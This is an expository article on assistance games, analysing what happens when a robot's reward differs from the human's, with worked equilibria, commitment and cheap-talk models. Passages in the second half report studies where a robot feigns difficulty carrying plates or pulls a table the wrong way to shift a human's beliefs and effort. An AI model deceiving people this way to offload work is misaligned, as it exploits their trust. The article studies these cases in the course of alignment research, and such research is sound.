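# Strategic human behaviour in assistance games when human and robot rewards differ

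## Assistance games and what a shared reward guarantees

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that has to help a person without knowing in advance what she wants. It has two players, a human H, who knows the goal, and a robot R, which has to infer it from her actions. In the standard version, both players receive the same score, which depends on how well the outcome suits the human. This shared score gives her every reason to make her wishes clear, and several useful theorems follow from it. If the robot's score differs from hers even in part, her actions become a way to steer a robot with somewhat different aims, and the theorems may fail. To see which ones fail, we first need to know where each one relies on the shared score.

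### From inverse reinforcement learning to a game

A reward function assigns a number to each pair of situation and action, and a reinforcement learning system chooses actions to make the sum of those numbers as large as possible. Writing down the right function is hard. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour. This requires an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward, usually that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, as if no robot were watching.

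*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two faults in using IRL to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee should not end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, more serious fault is that IRL doesn't account for teaching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach coffee-making, and a person who knew that the robot was learning would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. The paper therefore treats the robot as a player in a game with the person instead of a passive observer.

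Their game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or CIRL, is the standard definition of an assistance game. It consists of

- a set S of world states;
- a set of actions for each player, A^H and A^R;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function r(s, a^H, a^R; θ);
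- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀, and θ stays fixed throughout the game. Both players know P₀, but only H observes θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward r. The world then moves to a new state and the process repeats.

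The game gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn without requiring either, because their payoffs are identical and a robot that knows θ better earns more for both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has his own desires. They argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the robot. This is a substantive claim about how robots get their objectives, and the model assumes it.

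### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper illustrates the incentive to teach with a two-move game. H values a paperclip at θ, which is uniform on [0, 1], and a staple at 1 − θ. She moves first and makes (0,2), (1,1) or (2,0) items, written as (paperclips, staples). R sees her choice and then makes (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0). The reward is the total value of everything made.

The robot's move is easier to solve than H's. The robot gets no further information and the reward is linear in θ, so its best action is the one that would be best if θ equalled the mean of its belief (Theorem 2 of the paper, applied to this game). If the robot learned from H's choice only that θ lay between 0 and 1/3, it would act as though θ were 1/6. With mean m, staples are worth 90(1 − m), the mixture 50 and paperclips 90m. The robot therefore makes staples when m is below 4/9, paperclips when m is above 5/9, and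 the mixture in between.

Now suppose that H behaves as IRL assumes and maximises the value of her own two items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ, so she makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. The choice (1,1) is as good as the others only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this infers from (0,2) that θ is uniform on [0, 0.5), takes the mean of 0.25 and makes 90 staples. It responds to (2,0) with 90 paperclips and to (1,1) with the mixture.

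But a human who foresees these answers will compare totals over both moves.

| θ | (0,2), then (0,90) | (1,1), then (50,50) | (2,0), then (90,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | 92(1 − θ) | 51 | 92θ |
| 0.30 | 64.40 | 51 | 27.60 |
| 0.45 | 50.60 | 51 | 41.40 |
| 0.49 | 46.92 | 51 | 45.08 |

The middle column is highest when 51 exceeds both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, so she chooses (1,1) for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, this gets her 0.02 less from her own move and 4.1 more from the robot's. The robot has no reason to change its answers either, because its mean for θ falls to about 0.22 after (0,2), rises to about 0.78 after (2,0), and stays at 0.5 after (1,1). Each strategy is therefore a best response to the other. Theorem 3 states that there are games like this one, in which the human's best response to a robot running IRL is to violate the assumption on which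 that robot's IRL rests.

Averaged over all θ, expert behaviour yields a reward of 69 and the teaching strategy about 69.27. If the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be about 69.28, so one slightly wasteful action by the human recovers nearly all the reward lost to the robot's ignorance. The human benefits from this sacrifice because she shares the robot's reward.

### Instructive demonstrations in simulation

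Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger problem by simulating a robot on a grid. Reward depended on 3 or 10 features of the map, with weights θ drawn at random. In the first half of each run, H steered R while R inferred the weights using maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method. R then started from a random cell and had to collect reward alone. For the expert demonstration, H steered straight to the best spot and stayed there. For the instructive one, H balanced the reward along the path against how closely the path's mix of features matched what R would expect from someone with those weights. If there were two good areas, H might therefore visit both.

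Across 500 random reward parameters, the instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, including regret, the value lost because R acted on its estimate of θ instead of θ itself. On the two secondary measures, which compare the inferred reward with the true one, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. Regret was lowest when R expected moderately noisy behaviour. R learns nothing from a path if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between the many rewards that explain the path. A program played the human throughout, so the experiment shows what a person would gain by teaching but not whether people actually teach.

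### One planner for two players

Later sections test four guarantees of the shared-reward model: that a single-agent method finds the best pair of strategies, that the robot's belief is all it needs to remember, that this belief is correct if the robot knows the human's policy, and that the pair can learn to cooperate with low regret. (The result that an uncertain robot has reason to let a person switch it off belongs with deference, and games with several humans have a section of their own.)

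The first guarantee is that a CIRL game can be reduced to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which makes it easier to solve. A POMDP is a planning problem for one decision-maker who cannot see the full state of the world. The decision-maker keeps a probability distribution over possible states, updates it with each observation, and uses it to plan. Problems with two decision-makers who each hold private information are far harder in general. In a CIRL game, though, the only private information is θ, so an imagined coordinator who sees everything public can plan for both players. At each step, the coordinator gives R an action and H a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper shows that the coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and that the coordinator can match the reward of any pair of policies in the original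 game.

The number of possible rules for H still grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game with two ingredients, where each player can prepare one, prepare the other or do nothing. With six possible recipes, the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options per step. The paper's method reduces these to three, one for each robot action. Because H knows θ, the method can compute her best action directly once the robot's plan is fixed, and discard every other rule. With three recipes, the running time fell from 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second.

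Both steps need the shared reward. The coordinator maximises one sum, and Malik and colleagues find the human's best action from the same table of values they use to score the robot's plan. With two reward functions, there are two tables and no single quantity to maximise. The shared reward also makes the optimal pair stable, because neither player could gain by departing from it without raising the common total, which is already at its maximum. But it cannot ensure that the players reach that pair. The reduction assumes that they coordinate perfectly before H sees θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is "clearly infeasible in reality".

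The second guarantee, a corollary of the first, is that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and R's belief about θ. R can therefore discard the record of past actions and keep a probability distribution over θ. The proof uses the coordinator, so it also requires a shared reward. Players whose rewards differ may have reason to respond to how a belief came about, for instance to punish an earlier move.

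### How the robot reads the human's actions

The robot R updates its belief by Bayes' rule, so the new probability of each θ is proportional to the old one times the probability that a human with that θ would have acted as H did. If R has the right policy for H, the posterior is correct, though it may be imprecise. After H chooses (1,1) in the paperclip game, R knows only that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. This guarantee is the only one of the four whose formula does not contain the robot's reward. R uses the shared reward a step earlier, to work out which policy to expect from H.

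*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a human who is teaching a robot. She is noisily rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures how reliably she picks the best option and Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action. Q includes the action's effect on what the robot believes, which makes her pedagogic. The robot is pragmatic because it uses this same policy in Bayes' rule, and so interprets her actions as chosen with its beliefs in mind.

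In one kitchen example, H wants soup, R initially believes she wants salad, and H at one point waits. A robot that takes her behaviour at face value fails to infer that she wants soup. From the same actions, the pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup. In games with four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% for standard IRL. With a very noisy human (β = 1), the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

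Fisac and colleagues note that there may be more than one such equilibrium. If both players take a red button to mean "fetch the red object", pressing it is the best way to get the red object, but the reversed code works equally well once both expect it. A common reward gives the players a reason to agree on a code but does not determine which one.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fisac found a class of games in which a code emerges with ordinary IRL as its starting point. In their example, two blocks are already stacked and two more must be placed, one by H and then one by R. Goal A needs both new blocks at the side, and goal B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. Working alone, a human who wants A would place her block at the side, while one who wants B could start with either placement. If R starts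 with probability b on A and sees H place her block at the side, literal IRL raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2 this is one third, so R puts its block on top and completes B. If H places hers on top instead, R concludes that she wants B and completes it by placing its own at the side, so neither move gets her A.

One further round of reasoning removes the trap. Suppose H anticipates this literal robot, with some noise in its choices (set to 1 here). With b = 0.2, a human who wants A expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top, so they choose the side. A human who wants B expects 1.32 from the side and 1.76 from the top, so they choose the top. A robot that reasons this far treats a block at the side as conclusive evidence that the human wants A, whatever its prior.

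Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of this kind yields an optimal equilibrium whenever every goal has its own signalling actions and using them does not reduce task value. The paperclip game meets neither condition, because three actions cannot separate a continuum of θ values and choosing (1,1) usually lowers H's reward. The proof also relies on the common payoff. If either player deviates, the new pair of strategies is scored on the same objective, and the original pair already earns as much as a fully informed team could, so neither player gains by deviating.

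To assist real people, R needs a model of their policy, and models derived from theory have predicted it poorly. Once the human policy is fixed, finding the robot's best response is again a single-agent POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used this in *AssistanceZero* to train an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. The same team found that models of the human that simply maximised reward predicted people's actions far worse than models fitted to recordings of play. The recordings came from five people who wanted a house built and had no motive to mislead their helper, so the fitted policy describes cooperative behaviour.

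### Regret over repeated rounds

The fourth guarantee concerns whether the players can learn matching strategies, without assuming they start with them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), also from July 2026, has the strongest result. It studies T rounds of play, each with a new preference θ from a sequence fixed before play begins. H sees θ and acts, the assistant sees only her action before responding, and both receive a common reward between 0 and 1. The assistant also observes that reward, which the robot in the 2016 game does not use as evidence.

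They measure performance by α-assistance regret, which is α times the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, minus the total the players earned. With α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, they give efficient algorithms for both players whose regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and terms in the number of actions. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the rate improves to √T. Ignoring the same factors, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 per round in the first case and 0.01 in the second. This shortfall is relative to 63% of the best total, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory (RP ≠ NP) is false.

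H runs a planning algorithm that chooses policies for both players. She follows her own policy and rarely changes it, while the assistant adapts quickly to whatever has been earning reward. The planner treats an assistant policy as a menu that lists the assistant's response to each human action. It can value a menu at the highest reward on it under θ because H picks from the menu and has the same reward as the assistant. If her reward were different, her favourite item could be bad for the assistant, and an assistant that learned from its own payoffs would gradually move to other menus.

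The bound also depends on preferences not reacting to earlier play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that when there are three possible preferences and only two human actions to signal them, an opponent who chooses each round's preference based on earlier rounds can force a regret of at least T/6 over T rounds, so the average regret per round does not shrink to zero.

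## The game when the robot's reward differs from the human's

In practice, a robot's reward can differ in several ways from that of the person it helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that only missing information can put the robot in conflict with her.

### How rewards come to differ

The robot may also work for someone other than the human. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell observed that Facebook has features for how much people engage with its site but none for how much they regret it. A recommender system that relies on those features serves the operator better than the user. The same problem can arise without an operator if the robot serves several people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the robot maximises the sum of N people's payoffs, so each person faces a robot whose reward includes other people's payoffs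 as well as her own.

The robot's reward may include a penalty for its own effort. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a person and a robot setting a table. Both want more plates on it, but each would prefer the other to carry them. Economists study a related problem called moral hazard, in which an agent who does the work while someone else collects the reward will put in less effort if nobody can see how hard he works. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that AI systems face similar incentives when people give them tasks.

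A robot may also pursue a person's long-run interest against her present wishes. For example, a rehabilitation robot that does all the lifting doesn't help the patient recover. Losey and Sadigh asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with the help of a robot that was also rewarded for keeping them involved. When the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start, people worked more, though the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, although this was still part of its objective.

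Finally, someone may have given the robot the wrong objective. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a poorly or incompletely defined objective as a standard instance of the alignment problem. A robot that learns its objective from people can still get it wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which a learner mistakes the long-run value of a situation for its immediate reward. With the example's parameters set to ε = 0.1 and M = 2, the best policy earns about 0.083 per step on average, while the policy that maximises the learned reward earns −1.

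Such a mismatch can arise in ordinary assistive tasks. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024) simulated robots that feed, bathe or give a drink to a user. The user's reward has one part for the task and another for how the robot performs it, since she dislikes spilled food and rough contact. The robot receives only the task part. In the feeding task, averaged over four kinds of user, a robot trained on the user's full reward earned her 116.0 points per episode and always succeeded. A robot trained with the same algorithm on the task reward alone earned her 109.1 points and succeeded 98.8% of the time, and its penalty for spills was more than six times as large. A robot that predicted her movements and added an estimate of her preferences to its own reward earned her 118.7 points.

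The mismatch reduced this user's reward by only about 6%, presumably because most of her reward came from the food arriving. The users were programs that learned alongside the robot, so the experiment measures how much a mismatch lowers the user's reward but not how real people would respond to it.

### Two reward functions in one game

To model these cases, we keep the states, actions, transition rule, prior P₀ and discount factor of the standard game and replace the single reward r with two:

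- r_H(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which H receives;
- r_R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which R receives.

A pair of policies (π^H, π^R) then has two values, V_H and V_R, which are the expected discounted sums of the two rewards. This is a general-sum game. Setting r_R = r_H recovers the standard assistance game, and r_R = −r_H gives the zero-sum version, which belongs with the discussion of repeated play. Both players know both reward functions, but only H knows θ. In the feeding task, θ represents the user's preferences, and r_R does not depend on it. In other cases, r_R depends on θ but reaches its maximum at a different point from r_H, and the bias b measures how far apart the two maxima are.

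One way to simplify the problem is to hold the human's policy fixed. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) does this in a game where the human and robot have separate rewards and the human acts after seeing the robot's move. This approach works for any two rewards, but it assumes the human won't change her behaviour once she sees how the robot uses it.

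### From a joint plan to an equilibrium

Lazarski and Fisac define solving an assistance game as finding the team strategy with the highest expected return. When H and R have different rewards, there is usually no such strategy, because the pair of policies that is best for H is not best for R. The imagined coordinator could still maximise a weighted sum of V_H and V_R, and the POMDP reduction would still work. But the result would only be a recommendation that either player might gain by ignoring, and choosing the weights would mean deciding in advance whose interests matter more.

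An equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, replaces the joint optimum. Because R has to draw inferences from H's behaviour, the appropriate kind is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the strategies are best responses to each other and the beliefs follow from them by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The problem is circular because R's belief depends on the policy it expects from H, her policy depends on how R will reply, and R's reply depends on its belief.

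The circle also rules out the usual method of solving such games, which works backwards from the last step. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) shows that this method works if the players' beliefs do not depend on the strategies they have been using. This condition holds, for instance, when the players share all their observations and actions one step late. In an assistance game H never discloses θ directly, so R's belief after an action depends on which values of θ it expected to lead H to take that action. The condition therefore fails whenever H's behaviour could reveal something about θ.

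The game may also have several equilibria, and the players may disagree about which is best. Losey and Sadigh's plate game has two time steps, and each player can bring up to two plates per step. Both receive one point for every plate on the table at the end. Bringing u plates in a step subtracts 0.2u² from the robot's reward or 0.25u² from the human's, and a prohibitive penalty stops them from carrying at the same time. If the robot brings all four plates, it earns 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the human earns 4. If the human brings them all, she earns 2 and the robot earns 4.

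Both outcomes are Nash equilibria when each player knows the other's costs. If the cost coefficient is below 1/3, the player who is carrying does best to continue, because a second plate adds one point and costs less than one point to carry. The idle player gains nothing by joining in. Losey and Sadigh assume that the players settle on the equilibrium in which the robot carries, but the payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium they reach.

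Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that equilibria in assistance games should be used "carefully". He was concerned that if a person encodes her preferences one way and the robot decodes them another, there is no limit to how badly the robot may perform. Players who share a reward would at least agree on which code is better, but the two players in the plate game would not, even after a full discussion.

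### Who can commit first

A player who can make a binding promise may be able to choose which equilibrium is played, or do better than in any equilibrium. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the resulting leadership game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower who knows that strategy chooses a best response. In the plate game, a robot that commits to carrying nothing earns 4, because the human then carries everything. If the human commits first, she earns 4 and the robot earns 2.4.

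*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) points out that a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy always does at least as well as in her best Nash equilibrium, since she can commit to her strategy from that equilibrium. A leader who can only commit to a single action may do worse. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives a stronger bound. The leader's highest payoff is at least what she would get in her best correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately recommends a move to each player.

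These results concern games in which each player picks from a finite list of strategies. An assistance game with finitely many actions and values of θ has this form if we treat a whole policy as one strategy, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do, and average the payoffs over θ. If the rewards are shared, who leads doesn't matter, because either player would choose their part of the same best pair of strategies.

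If the rewards differ, R has difficulty leading because it moves after H. To lead, it must commit to a rule for its replies before she acts, then follow that rule even when her action has given it a reason not to.

### Paperclips and staples with a biased robot

In this version of the paperclip game, H still values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, but R values them at θ + b and 1 − θ − b, so the two rewards differ more as b moves further from 0. Each player's reward is the total value, by their own weights, of everything made in both moves. R therefore adds b to its mean estimate of θ and applies its earlier thresholds to the sum, making the (50,50) mixture when the sum is between 4/9 and 5/9.

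A small bias b leaves the aligned equilibrium unchanged. After (1,1), R estimates 0.5 and still makes the mixture as long as 0.5 + b is at most 5/9, which means b is at most 1/18. R's responses to the other two actions also stay the same.

Just above 1/18, R responds to (1,1) by making 90 paperclips. This outcome is worth 1 + 90θ to the human, which is never more than the larger of 92θ and 92(1 − θ), so she has no reason to choose (1,1). There is still an equilibrium in which she makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. In this equilibrium she behaves as IRL assumes, because R no longer responds to (1,1) with the mixture of staples and paperclips that she previously chose it to get.

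When b = 0.1, a human with θ = 0.48 makes two staples, the robot adds 90 more, and she receives 92 × 0.52 = 47.84, down from the 51 she received from the mixture in the aligned equilibrium. By its own weights, the robot's payoff also falls, from 51 to 92 × 0.42 = 38.64. At θ = 0.52 the robot gains from the change, but averaged over all θ, both players' payoffs fall from 69.27 to 69.

R could prevent this loss by committing to answer (1,1) with the mixture. Both players would then receive 69.27 again. But once H has made one of each, R values 90 paperclips at 54 and the mixture at 50, so without a binding commitment it makes the paperclips. H expects this and doesn't choose (1,1).

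H could also help by committing, before she sees θ, to choose (1,1) whenever θ is between 0.41 and 0.50. R's estimate of θ after (1,1) would then be 0.455, just low enough for R to make the mixture. Compared with the equilibrium without promises, H gains about 0.08 on average and R about 0.9. But if H then finds that θ is 0.42, she would do better to break the promise, because she would get 53.36 from two staples and 51 from (1,1).

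As b increases further, H begins to misrepresent her preferences. If she demonstrates honestly, R estimates θ as 0.25 after seeing two staples. Once b reaches 7/36 (about 0.194), this estimate plus the bias is too high for R to make 90 staples, so at b = 0.2 it makes the mixture instead. A human with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips. If she makes two paperclips, R makes 90 more and her total is 47.84. If she makes two staples, R makes the mixture and her total is 50.96. She gives up 0.08 on her own move to gain 3.2 on the robot's. In the shared-reward game, a human made the same kind of sacrifice to inform the robot, but here she makes it to hide which item she prefers.

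Everyone with θ below 52/94 (about 0.553) does the same. R allows for this and raises its estimate of θ after two staples to 0.277. With the bias added, this estimate still leads R to make the mixture. As b approaches 11/36 (about 0.306), R responds to two staples with paperclips more and more often, and once b reaches that value, R makes paperclips whatever the human does. Her demonstration then affects only her own two items, so she is honest again and makes the ones she prefers.

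| b | R's answers to (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0) | H makes two staples if θ is below | Average for H | Average for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/18 | staples, mixture, paperclips | 0.446 | 69.27 | 69.27 |
| 0.10 | staples, paperclips, paperclips | 0.500 | 69.00 | 69.00 |
| 0.20 | mixture, paperclips, paperclips | 0.553 | 60.38 | 68.38 |
| 0.35 | paperclips, paperclips, paperclips | 0.500 | 46.50 | 78.00 |

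For b between about 0.168 and 0.194, the equilibria in the second and third rows both exist, so b alone does not determine the outcome. At b = 0.18, H and R both average 69 in the honest equilibrium, while in the other H averages 60.38 and R averages 67.58. Both players prefer the honest equilibrium, but neither can bring it about alone. If R expects some people who prefer paperclips to make staples, it treats staples as weaker evidence that H prefers them, which makes the pretence worthwhile.

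### Learning θ, acting on it and helping the human

When H and R share a reward and R learns θ, R tends to act on what it learns and make H better off, because better information can only raise their common payoff and R has an incentive to use it. When their rewards differ, we have to ask separately whether R learns θ, whether it acts on what it learns, and whether H benefits.

R can learn about θ without acting on it. At b = 0.35, R learns from the human's demonstration whether θ is above or below 1/2, as it did at b = 0.1, but it makes paperclips either way. In the feeding task of Qin and colleagues, a robot rewarded only for the task would have no reason to be gentler even if it knew the user's preferences exactly.

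R can also leave H worse off by learning θ and acting on it. Suppose b = 0.1 and R can observe θ directly. At θ = 0.46, R acts as if θ were 0.56 and makes paperclips, which gives H a total of 42.48. If R knows only that θ is below 1/2, it makes staples and H gets 49.68. Averaged over all θ, H receives 68.38 when R observes θ and 69 when R knows only which half θ is in, because the less informed R can't single out the values of θ where applying its bias would hurt H.

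Losey and Sadigh show that a false belief can be harmful or useful, using games with the roles reversed, where the human is uncertain about the robot's reward. In the plate game, the robot can bring one plate and then stop, as if carrying were hard for it. Suppose the human starts out fairly sure that the robot's cost of carrying is low. If she recognises the trick, she raises her estimate of the cost to only 0.22, and the robot has to carry everything. If she instead trusts the robot, assuming that it isn't trying to influence her, she raises her estimate to 0.43 and brings the next two plates herself. Her trust lowers her payoff from 4 to 2 and raises the robot's from 2.4 to 2.8.

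In another of their simulations, a human and a robot push a table towards a goal. The robot first pulls the table the wrong way to convince the human to take over, which lowers the total cost for both of them. So whether steering the human's beliefs harms her depends on the task as well as on the gap between the rewards.

### A quadratic benchmark

The paperclip game has only three robot actions, so its equilibria change in jumps. A smoother game makes it easier to compare mechanisms. Let θ be uniform on [0, 1], and let R choose any number a. The players' losses are

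- (a − θ)² for the human;
- (a − θ − b)² for the robot.

The human, H, wants a = θ and the robot, R, wants a = θ + b, where b ≥ 0 is known to both. Depending on the version of the game, before R chooses, H may send a message that doesn't directly affect her payoff, give a demonstration that lowers it, or make the decision herself.

Expected squared loss is smallest at the mean, so a robot whose belief has mean m chooses a = m + b. Let v be the variance that remains in the robot's belief, averaged over everything the robot might observe. The robot's expected loss is then v, and the human's is v + b², where the extra b² comes from the robot's bias.

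With b = 0.1, if R learns nothing, v is 1/12 and H loses about 0.093. If R learns which half of the interval contains θ, v falls to 1/48 and H's loss falls to about 0.031. If R learns θ exactly, H loses 0.01. Unlike in the paperclip game, better information for R always helps H on average, so before seeing θ she would be willing to promise to report it truthfully.

Once she has seen θ, however, she would rather R believed it was lower than it is. If θ = 0.5 and R believes her truthful report, it chooses 0.6. She wants 0.5, which R would choose if it believed that θ was 0.4. For every θ of at least b, she does best if R believes the value is θ − b. A robot that knows this will not simply believe what she tells it.

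## Reports that cost the human nothing

The simplest way for a person to tell a robot what she wants is to say so. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds no one and cannot be verified. Most typed instructions and answers to a robot's questions are close to cheap talk. It is also common outside robotics. Farrell and Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), suspect that people share most of their information without the costly signals that economists have studied so closely.

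When sending a message doesn't itself change the human's payoff, the message affects her payoff only through the robot's reply. She therefore picks the message whose expected reply she likes best, whatever the words literally mean. *Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017) treats any such message as meaning that the sender prefers the reply she expects it to get. The robot can act on that meaning directly if it shares the human's reward, but otherwise it has to work out what kind of human would want to send the message.

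### Why honesty breaks down

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows a number and sends a message about it to a receiver, whose action then determines both players' payoffs. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) restates the model's assumptions. The number is drawn from a continuous distribution on [0, 1]. For each value, each player has one best action, which rises with the number, and the sender's is always higher than the receiver's. The quadratic benchmark is the same model except that the receiver, R, wants the higher action.

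If R believed H's reports, H would report θ − b instead of θ. R could correct for this by adding b, but then H would report θ − 2b. Each correction gives H a reason to subtract another b, so the two never settle on an amount. If b = 0.1 and reports are limited to the range from 0 to 1, a person who wants 0.5 reports 0.4 in the first round, 0.3 in the second and 0 in the fifth. Everyone who wants less than she does also reports 0 by then, so R can no longer tell her apart from them.

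H can still convey some information about θ. Suppose that in equilibrium R sometimes chooses a₁ and sometimes a higher action a₂. H prefers whichever is closer to θ, so she gets R to choose a₁ when θ is below their midpoint and a₂ when it is above. The values of θ that lead to any one action therefore form an interval, and R learns from her message only which interval θ is in.

The same reasoning limits the number of intervals. Anyone whose report leads R to choose a₂ has a θ above the midpoint between a₁ and a₂. R's estimate is therefore also above the midpoint, and R adds b to it, so a₂ is at least b above the midpoint and at least 2b above a₁. All of R's actions lie between b and 1 + b, so R can have only finitely many. When b = 0.1 there can be at most six, and the exact solution has fewer.

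Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model has this form, and that if an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with any smaller number. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixes incorrect statements in the proof and leaves the theorem unchanged.

### Solving the benchmark

In the quadratic benchmark, R replies to each message with the middle of the interval plus b. A human whose θ lies exactly on a boundary must be equally far from the replies on either side, since otherwise people just next to her would switch messages. If the interval below the boundary has length L and the one above it has length L′, the distances are L/2 − b and L′/2 + b. Setting them equal gives

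L′ = L − 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b shorter than the one below it. With N intervals adding up to 1, the lowest has length 1/N + 2b(N − 1) and the highest 1/N − 2b(N − 1). The highest must have positive length, so N intervals are possible only when

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Three intervals require b below 1/12 and two require b below 1/4. From b = 1/4 upwards, H can convey nothing at all.

The intervals shrink towards the top because H is tempted to understate. R gives a low report little weight because H would like R to believe it anyway, but R can interpret a high report more precisely because it goes against that temptation.

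At b = 0.1 there can be two intervals, with lengths 0.7 and 0.3. H can say only "below 0.7" or "above 0.7". R plays 0.45 after the first report and 0.95 after the second. At θ = 0.7, both actions are 0.25 from the one H wants, as the boundary condition requires.

An interval of length L contributes L³/12 to the variance that remains after the message, so R's expected loss is (0.343 + 0.027)/12, or about 0.031. H's expected loss is b² higher, at about 0.041. In general, R's expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The table uses the largest possible N for each b.

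| b | Boundaries | R's loss with talk | H's loss with talk | H's loss with no communication | H's loss if R sees θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 | 0.0065 | 0.0069 | 0.0837 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 | 0.0858 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0933 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 | 0.1233 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

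R would lose 0.0833 in every row with no communication and nothing if it saw θ.

Talk helps both players whenever it conveys anything, but H loses a lot by not being believable. At b = 0.1, she loses 0.01 from R's bias and 0.031 from the vagueness of her own messages. At b = 0.02, the loss from vagueness is about sixteen times the loss from bias. For small b, the loss from vagueness is roughly b/3, while the loss from bias is b². Halving a small bias therefore only halves her loss, although it would cut the loss to a quarter if R could see θ.

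H's messages do not deceive R in any of these equilibria. R knows which values of θ correspond to each message, and its estimate is right on average. Crawford describes the vagueness as a by-product of the incentive to lie, and notes that both players would expect to do better if the sender could commit to telling the truth. H could also avoid the problem by making the decision herself, which falls under the topic of deference.

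### The equilibrium in which the robot ignores her

The game always has another equilibrium, called babbling, in which H's messages are unrelated to θ and R ignores them. H has no reason to choose her messages carefully if R ignores them all, and R has no reason to listen to messages that carry no information. Babbling is an equilibrium even when H and R share the same reward (b = 0). At b = 0.1, R plays 0.6 in this equilibrium, whatever H tells it.

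Crawford and Sobel showed that, under an extra condition that the benchmark satisfies, both players expect the highest payoff from the equilibrium with the most intervals. But this comparison applies before H has seen θ. Chen and colleagues do not find it a compelling reason to expect that equilibrium, because senders with different private information always disagree about which equilibrium is best. At b = 0.1, an H who sees θ = 0.6 gets exactly what she wants from a robot that ignores her, and any H who sees θ between 0.525 and 0.775 prefers this babbling equilibrium to the two-interval one.

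The usual way to eliminate implausible equilibria in signalling games is to restrict what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. This doesn't work for cheap talk. Because messages don't directly affect either player's reward, any equilibrium outcome can arise in an equilibrium where H sends every available message some of the time, so no message has to be unexpected.

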